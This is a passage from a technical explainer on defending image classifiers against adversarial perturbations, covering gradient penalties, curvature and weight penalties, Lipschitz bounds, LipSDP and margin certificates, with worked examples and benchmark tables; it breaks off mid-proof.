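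The method is least certain when estimating how training on one attack affects robustness to others. If the loss under fog falls between two uses of fog, the method splits the credit among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often each ran, so a harmful attack can get credit for improvement that the others produced. Even so, in fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, the team reports that the method achieves better overall robustness than existing methods and requires little computation.

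## Can a gradient penalty replace adversarial examples?

Adversarial training uses most of its computation to search for a harmful change to each training image. When the allowed change is very small, the search is unnecessary because the input gradient gives both the worst change and the resulting increase in loss. One can then train on the original images and add a penalty on the gradient to the ordinary loss. For years this method performed worse than adversarial training in experiments, but a 2024 study on ImageNet used it to come within five points of adversarial training.

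### From the worst change to a gradient norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at a training image x. For a small change δ,

𝓛(x + δ) ≈ 𝓛(x) + g · δ,

where g · δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. An attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best δ is the sign-aligned change ε × sign(g), which gives ε‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along g and gives ε‖g‖₂. For any norm, the largest value of g · δ over changes of size 1 is the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*. The worst small change therefore raises the loss by about

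ε × ‖g‖\*.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applied this to the version of adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues used, which averages the loss on the original image and on the attacked one:

½ [ 𝓛(x) + 𝓛(x + δ) ] ≈ 𝓛(x) + (ε/2) × ‖g‖\*.

The factor of one half arises only because half of the averaged loss comes from clean images. Training on attacked images alone, as Mądry and colleagues did, gives the penalty a weight of ε. In both cases, training on sufficiently small attacks amounts to penalizing the dual norm of the gradient. The derivation covers only attacks measured in the norm used for training, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found experimentally that training with one norm also helped against others.

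### A worked example

A logistic regression with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and no bias has the score s = 2x₁ − x₂. For an input with label +1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). At x = (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. The score falls by 0.3 to 1.2, and the loss rises to 0.263. Because the score is linear, this is the exact worst case.

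For the first-order estimate, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −1/(1 + e^1.5) = −0.182. Multiplying by the weights gives the gradient (−0.365, 0.182), whose ℓ1 norm is 0.547. The estimate is 0.201 + 0.1 × 0.547 = 0.256, which is 0.007 too low. Almost all the error comes from the curvature of the loss, which adds about ½ × 0.1² × 1.34 = 0.0067.

The curvature term grows with the square of the budget, so the estimate soon becomes poor:

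| ℓ∞ budget | Score after the worst change | Exact worst-case loss | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.701 | 0.749 |

A budget of 0.5 brings the score to zero, where the prediction flips and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The first-order estimate doesn't reach 0.693 until the budget is about 0.90, so anyone relying on it would think this input is safe up to almost twice the true distance. This is an easy case because only the loss function is nonlinear, whereas in a deep network the scores are nonlinear in the input too.

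### Double backpropagation

The gradient penalty is much older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1991 under the name double backpropagation, hoping that a network less sensitive to its inputs would generalize better. The name refers to the method's two backward passes. The first finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The norm of that gradient becomes part of the training loss, and the second pass goes back through the first to find how each weight affects that norm. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) applied the method to adversarial robustness in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

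Many gradient penalties square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, show that the squared penalty corresponds to an attacker who has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation δ, but whose objective subtracts a term that grows with that size. If the attacker maximizes g · δ − ‖δ‖²/(2c), the best perturbation has length c‖g‖\* and the maximum is (c/2)‖g‖\*². Increasing c reduces the weight on the subtracted term and increases the weight of the gradient penalty.

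A network can lower a penalty on the gradient of the loss by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary. In the logistic example, multiplying both weights by ten raises the score to 15, where the loss is almost flat. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient drops from 0.547 to about 0.000009, but the prediction still flips at a budget of exactly 0.5.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko introduced in 2017, takes the difference between the gradients of two class scores and sums its squared length over every pair of classes. Scaling up the weights increases this penalty, but scaling them down is a loophole, since dividing them all by ten makes the penalty a hundred times smaller without moving the decision boundary. However, this also shrinks the margins, which raises the classification loss.

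### How far the linear approximation holds

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one can move from an image before the linear prediction fails. The study used image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, and recorded the distance at which the features' response differed from the prediction by more than 10%. Distance was the root mean square change across the image, in grey levels (1/255 of the pixel range).

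For random changes, the median distance at which the approximation failed was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels in the seven ordinarily trained encoders, compared with usual attack budgets of four or eight grey levels. The approximation failed at even smaller distances in the direction to which the encoder was most sensitive. For four of the encoders, the median in that direction was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest distance measured.

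Adversarial training did not extend this range. The team tested ResNet-50 networks (a common convolutional design) trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, and the median distance stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels. The gradient did shrink, and the squared response it predicts fell by a factor of about 1,700. But the actual squared response to larger random changes peaked at 658 times the prediction, compared with 2.6 times without adversarial training. A small gradient at the clean image can therefore make a network look less sensitive than it is.

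These measurements concern features and mostly random directions, so they don't directly give the error in the loss under attack. A second experiment comes closer by using DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear and steps just past the nearest predicted boundary. If the classifier were linear, the first step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, even though the typical step was about a tenth of a grey level. But the scores typically moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, so the linear prediction was still a reasonable guide to the size of the effect.

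### Penalizing curvature

If the linear approximation fails because the loss curves, training can also penalize the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They then penalized the curvature directly, along the sign of the gradient, and reported robustness on par with adversarial training. Curvature in a given direction is the rate at which the gradient changes along it, so it can be estimated from the gradients at two nearby points.

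This need not conflict with the short linear range that Szymkowiak and colleagues found. They measured error relative to the linear prediction, and adversarial training makes that prediction much smaller, so the absolute error can shrink greatly while the relative error stays the same.

A local-linearity penalty targets the error itself. Qin and colleagues proposed one in 2019 that penalizes

| 𝓛(x + δ) − 𝓛(x) − g · δ |,

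the part of the loss increase that the gradient fails to predict. It still needs a search for a bad δ, but a shorter one than PGD training uses. Rocamora and colleagues later removed the search. They pick two random points within the budget and a random point on the line between them, and penalize the squared difference between the loss at the middle point and the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the ends. The difference is zero wherever the loss is linear, and computing it takes no input gradients.

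Local linearity also matters for adversarial training with a single attack step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network after catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness that such training can cause. The network had trained on one-step changes of 8/255. It classified most images correctly after a one-step change of 6/255, but far fewer after a change of 2/255. Between the clean image and the adversarial example used in training, the loss now rose and then fell.

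SORA measures how much the loss bends during training, with almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes the gradient at the starting image, and extending the weight update's backpropagation by one layer gives the gradient at the attacked image. While the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point the same way. In one run, their alignment began to drop at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under the one-step attack. SORA uses this measurement to adjust the attack's step size. If the slope has halved after one step, a parabola with those slopes peaks after two steps, so SORA can aim near the peak instead of overshooting it.

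### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman replaced the second backward pass with a subtraction. They compute the gradient once, take a unit vector d along it, and approximate the squared gradient norm by

[ (𝓛(x + hd) − 𝓛(x)) / h ]²,

with a small step h. Training treats d as fixed, so an ordinary backward pass is enough to update the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

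The approximation error is useful here because it includes some of the loss's curvature. In the logistic example, the exact gradient norm is 0.547, while moving each input by 0.1 in the worst direction and dividing the rise in the loss by 0.1 gives 0.619. If the step is as large as the attack budget, the rise in the loss is exactly what a one-step attack would cause. A finite-difference penalty therefore lies between a pure gradient penalty and single-step adversarial training.

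The CIFAR-10 results follow the pattern expected of a first-order method. Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks on 1,000 images and kept the best result for each image.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
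| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

At an attack budget of 8/255, the PGD network trained at 2/255 is about five points more robust than Finlay and Oberman's best models, and the one trained at 8/255 is nearly 13 points more robust. They cite the smaller gap when they describe the advantage of adversarial training. On ImageNet, they raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, with training taking 34 hours instead of 20. At 8/255, top-5 accuracy was only 4.1%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

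### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

The strongest case for the plain penalty comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024). The paper first compares the loss gradients of published ImageNet networks. The gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged between 2,408 and 3,892 in ordinarily trained networks, and between 34 and 57 in adversarially trained networks of the same designs. In an adversarially trained Swin-B, a mid-sized image transformer, the norm averaged 11 on images where a PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

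They then trained a Swin-B on clean images only, with the objective

0.8 × 𝓛(x) + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∇ₓ𝓛(x)‖₁.

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for rescaling pixel values before they enter the network. The penalty's weight relative to the clean loss is 1.5 times what the first-order derivation gives for training on attacked images alone. The comparison network used three-step PGD training, and both networks started from an ordinary pretrained network.

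| Training | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the computing time. The gap to PGD widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, which again fits a first-order method. The gap might be wider at the small budgets if the PGD network had been trained on those. A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to about 52.5% but lowered standard accuracy by 1.5 points. Doubling the number of attack iterations lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the result is probably not due to gradient masking, where attacks fail because the gradients are misleading.

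In a smaller test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with PGD training. Standard accuracy was higher with the penalty, at 77.74% against 69.81%. This comparison is less informative because the PGD network was weaker than the one Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

### Why the activation function matters

Earlier attempts had used nearly the same penalty with much poorer results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference largely to the activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and made copies with GELU and SiLU, similar functions that curve smoothly at zero, where ReLU has a corner. After brief fine-tuning, they trained every version with the gradient penalty and, separately, on adversarial examples.

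| Activation | Gradient penalty: standard accuracy | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD training: standard accuracy | PGD training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with PGD training. This is probably because a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear in the input, so their slopes are constant within each piece and jump at the borders. Double backpropagation computes how the weights change the slopes within the current piece but leaves out the jumps, so an update meant to shrink the gradient may fail to do so. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did become more robust, perhaps because their penalty uses a finite difference, which compares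 the loss at two separate points and so includes the effect of any jumps between them.

Even smooth networks trained successfully only with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training. Earlier experiments may have failed for this reason too.

In adversarial training, a smoother activation does not always make a network more robust. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation bends, using three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robustness peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Standard SiLU's is 0.5, so a sharper bend would have helped. They trained only one network per setting and did not test gradient penalties.

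### What the penalty misses

At clean images, the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient averages 0.31 in both ImageNet transformers, and the curvature is similar, at 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with PGD training. But as a clean image is moved toward its attacked version, the gradient and the curvature both rise faster in the network trained with the penalty. PGD training lowers the loss at the attacked image, while the penalty acts only at the clean one. Combining the two methods added little in a short test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the PGD-trained network for one more pass with the penalty applied to attacked images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 56.12% to 56.49%.

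The penalty was at least more stable than one-step adversarial training, the kind that needs the least compute. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer with a one-step attack from a random start, robustness collapsed after about 43 passes through the data. By pass 57, accuracy was 52% under the one-step attack but below 10% under PGD. Wang, Li and colleagues trained with one step at the same budget without a collapse, so the result depends on the training recipe. A penalty on the slope at the clean image does not encourage a network to bend the loss around one-step examples.

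Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. In another experiment, the team trained the gradient of a class score to line up with the edges in the picture, as it tends to do in robust networks, without constraining its size. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 35.02%.

No direct replication of the ImageNet result seems to have appeared by late 2026, and newer papers that mention gradient penalties mostly treat them as something to improve on. *DREG* (2026), which tests penalties for general use, found that an input-gradient penalty consistently did worse than a penalty on the derivatives of each layer. It argues that the gradient of the whole network can look harmless while individual layers amplify or distort the signal. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) concerns attributions, which estimate how much each pixel influenced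 a prediction. It favours indirect ways of reducing curvature because an explicit gradient penalty takes substantial computation.

### Training without input gradients

All the penalties on g need at least one derivative with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, published in August 2026, get similar information from the forward pass. Their method starts from the fact that a ReLU layer only removes the negative part of its input. If the values entering the layer are (3, −4), the output is (3, 0), and the ReLU has added a correction of (0, 4). For each layer, the method does the following:

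1. Compute the correction, which is the layer's values after the ReLU minus the values before it.
2. Pass the correction through all the later layers with their ReLUs left out. The result is a direction in which the output scores can move.
3. Add a random multiple of that direction, between −1 and 1, to the network's scores, and penalize any departure from the original prediction.

Some evidence links these corrections to adversarial examples. Running them backwards through the earlier layers gives directions in the input, seven for the MNIST network that Johnson and Rim tested. AutoAttack fooled the ordinary version of this network on 28.0% of digits. When they removed the part of each attack that lay along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions instead, out of 784 dimensions, lowered it only to 25.4%.

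Training took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, about as long as PGD training with 2.8 attack steps and roughly a ninth as long as PGD training with 40. Johnson and Rim give the ℓ2 budget as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, so a budget of 0.15 allows a change of about 1.4 on a typical digit. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
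|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasize that their method matches three-step PGD up to a budget of 0.02. But an undefended network loses less than one point at that budget, so the methods have little room to improve on it or differ from each other. They also chose their network from 25 random initializations by validation accuracy, and the differences at small budgets amount to a few test digits. At larger budgets, which are more informative, the method is much better than no defence and clearly worse than PGD, because the corrections describe the network only near the clean image. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.15, half the usual MNIST budget, the method's accuracy was 12.57%, compared with 47.76% for 40-step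 PGD. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and do not claim that the method works on larger images.

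## How do weight penalties lower the Lipschitz constant?

A gradient penalty reduces a network's slope at its training images but does little to constrain it elsewhere. A penalty on the weights can limit the slope everywhere, because every input passes through the same weights. Limiting how much each layer can amplify a change also limits how much the whole network can amplify it, whatever the input. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, gave this as a reason to prefer weight penalties to adversarial training, which reduces sensitivity around the training data but may not do so around new data. However, a bound for the whole network calculated from the bounds for single layers can be far higher than the network's actual Lipschitz constant.

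### The composition rule

Suppose layer f has Lipschitz constant K and the next layer, g, has constant M. Two inputs at distance d come out of f at most Kd apart, and out of g at most MKd apart. Hence

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) × Lip(f),

and by repetition the product of all the layers' constants bounds the constant of the network. With distances in ℓ2, the usual parts of a network have these constants:

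- A linear layer Wx + b has the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch any vector. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another.
- A ReLU has constant 1. Luo and colleagues correct two published values for other functions: sigmoid has ¼ and softmax ½, where earlier papers gave 1 for both.
- A residual connection, x + f(x), has at most 1 + Lip(f), because the constants of added functions add up.

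For a plain ReLU network, the bound is therefore the product of the layers' spectral norms. It grows exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

### How loose the product can be

Suppose a network has two inputs, first-layer weights diag(2, 0.5), a ReLU, and second-layer weights diag(0.5, 2). Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is 4. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the network computes max(x₁, 0) and max(x₂, 0), and its true constant is 1. Ten copies of this network in a row still have a true constant of 1, while the product bound is 4¹⁰, just over a million.

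The bound is loose here because the two layers stretch different directions. ReLUs can also make it loose. For example, a network with one input x can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) and subtract the second from the first. The output is x, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2. The network would output 2x without the ReLUs, but they always turn off one of the two units, so only the other contributes to the output.

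### Penalizing the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato add the squared spectral norm of every layer to the training objective:

average loss + (λ/2) × Σ σ(W)².

Computing all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would take too long, so they estimate the largest by power iteration. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) writes out the steps, here with u and v exchanged:

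1. Start from a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Estimate the spectral norm as uᵀWv.

Each round of power iteration turns v further toward the direction that W stretches most. For W = diag(2, 0.5), whose spectral norm is 2, starting from v = (0.6, 0.8) gives an estimate of 1.904 after one round and 1.9996 after two. Training changes the weights only slightly per step, so the v from one step is a good starting point for the next, and Yoshida and Miyato found one round per step sufficient.

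The spectral norm penalty is σ²/2, where σ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. Its gradient with respect to W is σuvᵀ, where u and v are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. For W = diag(2, 0.5), the gradient is diag(2, 0), so the penalty lowers the 2 and doesn't change the 0.5. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of all squared weights, would shrink both by the same proportion. Yoshida and Miyato object that a matrix trained with weight decay shrinks its input in every direction and may lose information that the network needs.

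Yoshida and Miyato flatten a convolutional layer's filters into a matrix and penalize its spectral norm. This norm can be smaller than the layer's Lipschitz constant because neighbouring image patches overlap, so one pixel enters the calculation several times. For example, a 3 × 3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9, so its flattened matrix has norm 1/3. But the filter leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged except at the borders, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is about 1. The product of the flattened norms is therefore not a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant unless corrected for the overlap.

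In the experiments with batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the highest standard accuracy in all four combinations of network and dataset. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for example, reached 69.7% with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with no penalty. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better in two of the four combinations. This is decent evidence that the spectral penalty need not reduce standard accuracy, but standard accuracy doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

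### Pulling the weights towards orthogonality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the idea of regularizing spectral norms for robustness, though the 2013 paper had no algorithm or experiment for it. Their own penalty acts on all the singular values:

(c/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖² = (c/2) × Σ (σᵢ² − 1)²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm on the left adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero only when every singular value is 1, as in an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. (For a matrix with more columns than rows, WWᵀ takes the place of WᵀW.)

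Cisse and colleagues apply the penalty as a separate update after each ordinary training step:

W ← (1 + s)W − s × WWᵀW.

This changes a singular value σ to σ + sσ(1 − σ²), so values below 1 rise and values slightly above 1 fall. For s = ½, the new value is σ(3 − σ²)/2. Brau and colleagues point out that this is Björck's iteration, a 1971 algorithm for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. Close to 1, each step leaves an error of about 1.5 times the square of the previous error, so the error shrinks quickly in the last steps. The iteration can also fail. A singular value of 3 grows to 9 in size and then to 351. Rescaling W first, so that no singular value exceeds 1, prevents this.

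The rest of the network needs changes too. Cisse and colleagues divide the output of a convolution by the square root of the filter width (in one dimension) to correct for overlapping patches. They also replace the sum of two signals in a residual network with a weighted average, using learned weights that sum to 1. This keeps the constant at 1 if both signals have constant 1. To save time on large fully connected layers, they update a random sample of the rows.

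Orthogonality also prevents the mismatch between layers in the diag(2, 0.5) example, because a product of square orthogonal matrices is orthogonal and has norm exactly 1. Only the ReLUs can still make the product bound loose. Cisse and colleagues also favored orthogonality because they considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value during training unless the rows were orthogonal, but a month later Yoshida and Miyato were doing it with one round of power iteration.

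Cisse and colleagues report that Parseval networks matched the best standard accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Street View House Numbers, and resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary networks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone. The paper predates AutoAttack by three years, so its comparison with ordinary networks is probably more reliable than its absolute robustness figures.

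### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

Training minimizes the sum of the classification loss and the penalty, so a spectral norm σ settles where a small increase would raise the penalty as much as it lowers the classification loss. Suppose the classification loss falls by 0.05 per unit increase in σ. With λ = 0.01, the value Yoshida and Miyato used, the spectral penalty rises at a rate of 0.01 × σ, so the two rates are equal at σ = 5.

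The Parseval penalty has a similar problem. It is flat around σ = 1, so it hardly corrects small deviations. Running Björck's iteration to convergence after every training step would remove them, but Brau and colleagues consider that too much computation. The deviations also multiply across layers, so if each of twenty layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 2.65.

Power iteration underestimates a weight matrix's spectral norm until it converges, because the matrix can't stretch any vector of length 1 by more than that norm. One round per training step is accurate enough for a penalty, but a proof that relies on the estimate could claim a Lipschitz bound that is too low.

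After training with a weight penalty, one can still get a guaranteed bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by accurately computing the spectral norms of the final weights and multiplying them. The penalty doesn't ensure in advance that this bound will be small, whereas networks constructed to keep an exact bound throughout training do.

### Why the margin matters too

A penalty can lower the constant simply by shrinking all the scores, but the margins then shrink in proportion and the network is no more robust. If L is the constant of the whole list of scores, no change smaller than

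m(x) / (√2 × L)

can flip the prediction at x. The √2 appears because the margin is a difference between two scores, and both may move. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with constant 1, trained without regard to margins, can produce certificates that are correct and close to zero.

The constant also limits how large margins can be. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart. The difference between those two classes' scores has opposite signs at the two images, so it must change by at least the sum of the two margins, and it can change by at most √2 × L × d. With L = 1 and d = 2, the two margins average at most 1.41, so a two-class network can be at most about 80% confident on an image with an average margin. Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence rises above that level, which is one reason the classification loss works against the penalty.

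### Measuring the constant after training

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. The paper automated the product bound for any differentiable program and refined it for fully connected networks, sometimes lowering it by a factor of 8. For image networks such as AlexNet, both bounds remained extremely large, and the paper did not establish how close they were to the exact constants.

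LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes all the layers into account together. For a network with one hidden layer, let Δx be a change in the input, and let Δv, Δz and Δy be the resulting changes before the ReLUs, after them and at the output. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so every neuron satisfies

Δzᵢ × (Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ) ≤ 0.

LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers tᵢ and the largest number F such that

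‖Δx‖² − F‖Δy‖² + Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δz, including combinations that the network could never produce. In a real network the sum is never positive, so ‖Δx‖² must be at least F‖Δy‖², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√F. Finding F is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle.

In the diag(2, 0.5) example, the multipliers 0.5 and 8 with F = 1 turn the left side into

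(Δx₁ − 0.5Δz₁)² + (Δx₂ − 2Δz₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant of 1, where the product bound gave 4. A cheaper variant uses one multiplier for the whole layer and gets 2.125. In the example with max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), even full LipSDP gives 2, no better than the product. It knows that each slope is between 0 and 1, but has no way to use the fact that the two units are never on together.

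The computation LipSDP needs grows steeply with depth, because one matrix covers all the layers. The usual remedy is to split the network into blocks and multiply the blocks' bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, did this for a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 60 neurons. The layer-by-layer product bound was 50,682, while LipSDP in blocks gave 1.29 after 109 seconds. Random weights may exaggerate the gap, but it shows how much the product bound can overstate the Lipschitz constant.

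Their own method replaces the large matrix with a series of small problems, one per layer, so that the cost grows only linearly with depth. It also bounds the local constant, within a ball around a chosen input:

1. Compute each neuron's value at the centre of the ball.
2. Bound how far that value can move within the ball, using the Lipschitz bound for the layers so far.
3. Narrow the neuron's range of slopes. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout the ball, its slope is exactly 1; if it stays negative, the slope is exactly 0.
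4. Use the narrower slopes in the next layer's problem.

The local method gives tighter bounds on smaller balls. For a random five-layer network, the product bound was 67.0, while the most accurate version of the local method gave 12.2 within a radius of 5, 1.61 within 1/5, and 0.235 within 1/625. The last bound was exact to three digits, because the local constant is at least the gradient norm at the centre, which was also 0.235.

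### Comparing a standard and a robust network

Xu and Sivaranjani then tested whether these bounds track robustness. They trained two MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, one normally and one with a penalty on the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. Both classified at least 98% of the test digits correctly. For each radius, the table gives the mean local bound around 20 inputs and the share of test digits misclassified after an ℓ2 PGD attack of that radius.

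| Radius | Local bound, ordinary | Local bound, penalized | Errors under PGD, ordinary | Errors under PGD, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The penalized network had the lower mean bound and the lower error rate at all eight radii tested. Xu and Sivaranjani conclude that the estimates align closely with robustness. That seems a little strong, because the comparison covers one pair of networks and the differences in the bounds don't match the differences in error rate in size. At a radius of 1/2, the error rates differ by a factor of more than two and the bounds by less than a third. At 1/256, the bounds differ by a factor of 2.4, while the error rates differ by eight digits in 10,000. The mismatch may be partly because the comparison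 leaves out the margins.

They use margins when they certify the penalized network. A local Lipschitz bound L holds only inside its ball, so the certified distance for an input with margin m is the smaller of m/(√2 × L) and the ball's radius. A smaller ball gives a lower L but also limits the certified distance more. Using the best radius for each of the 20 inputs, they certified a mean distance of 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the distance given by the product bound of 236. PGD with a radius of 0.5, about 40 times the mean certified distance, still failed on more than 95% of the test digits. The certified distances imply a mean margin of only about 0.67, so even a perfect estimate of L might not have closed that gap.

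### Convex training for shallow networks

In 2022, Pauli and colleagues proposed penalizing LipSDP's bound during training, which makes sense if LipSDP gives better bounds than the product. However, the training problem is not convex, and their algorithm, ADMM, which alternates between parts of the problem, is not guaranteed to converge.

*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, June 2026) offers a partial remedy. The method minimizes half the squared prediction error plus a multiple of ρ, where √ρ is the LipSDP bound. It starts from a trained network with one hidden layer and freezes everything that makes the problem non-convex: which hidden units are on for which training points, the output weights, and LipSDP's multipliers. The predictions are then linear in the remaining weights, and a standard solver can find the best ones. The method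 then recomputes the multipliers for the new weights and repeats. The starting network is always among the permitted solutions, so the objective can't get worse. Each round finds the best network with that on-off pattern and those output weights, which may be far from the best network overall.

On five small regression problems, with 100 hidden units, the method lowered the objective by 3.7% to 7.5% on average compared with ADMM. The guarantee depends on keeping the full on-off pattern. When Yin and Lesage-Landry kept a random half of the units' patterns, the objective was worse than ADMM's on every dataset, and on two it roughly doubled. Robustness improved less consistently than the objective. On four of the datasets, the method had the lowest median error without an attack and under PGD attacks of two strengths, but only when it started from some of the networks.

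The method only handles networks with one hidden layer and a single output number, so it doesn't apply to the image classifiers discussed so far. Yin and Lesage-Landry leave deep networks to future work, but they note that a convex formulation of ordinary deep-network training already exists, so an extension is at least plausible.

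## When does a built-in Lipschitz bound replace a verifier?

A weight penalty lowers a network's Lipschitz constant without fixing its value. If engineers instead build the network so that its constant cannot exceed 1, they can use its scores for any image to calculate a distance within which the prediction cannot change, without running a verifier. The guarantee is strongest for changes measured in ℓ2, and the guaranteed distance may be much smaller than the true safe distance.

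### The margin certificate

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the guarantee that Xu and Sivaranjani later used to certify their network. If the scores have ℓ2 constant L and the predicted class y has margin m(x), no change shorter than

r = m(x) / (√2 × L)

can alter the prediction. The proof has three steps:

1. A change δ moves the score vector by v = F(x + δ) − F(x), and v has length at most L × ‖δ‖.
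2. The gap between the scores of y and any other class c changes by v_y − v_c. This is the dot product of v with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 × L × ‖δ‖.
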